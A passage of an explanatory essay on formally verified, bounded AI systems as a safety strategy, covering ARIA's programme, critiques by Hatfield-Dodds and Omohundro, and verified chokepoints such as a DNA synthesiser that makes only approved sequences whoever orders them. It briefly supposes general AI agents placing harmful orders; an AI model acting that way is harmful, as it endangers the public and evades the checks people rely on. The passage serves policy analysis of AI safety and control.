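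Bounded systems could make electricity cheaper, medicine supplies more reliable and software free of exploitable bugs. Ammann thinks there are more suitable domains than people expect, but doesn't estimate how much of AI's value they represent. One commenter asked her what fraction of economically valuable work people could formally verify this way.

As another invented example, suppose 40% of the value of general AI comes from tasks that engineers can specify, and certified systems capture 80% of that. People who use only certified systems would then get 32% of the total value. In Dalrymple's strategic game, that could be enough for rivals who trusted each other to wait. But a company whose competitors were already selling the other 68% would find it hard to hold back.

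Critics answer that companies are deploying general agents anyway. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified tools, but considers it no substitute for work on AI safety. He also thinks building such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Omohundro shares part of this worry. He hopes governments can regulate powerful AI if it needs enormous data centres, but he thinks recent results suggest that even models small enough for a phone may be able to cause harm.

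Critics can also point out that ARIA has abandoned its hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not become openly available. Its revised programme depends on many AI agents to write software and proofs.

Bounded systems could still reduce the danger from general agents without replacing them. A DNA synthesiser that makes only approved sequences offers the same protection whether a person or an AI agent places the order, and nobody has to verify the agent. This approach requires much less restraint from AI companies than replacing general agents would, and it is closer to what ARIA is now trying to do. However, each system protects only against the kinds of attack it is designed to stop.
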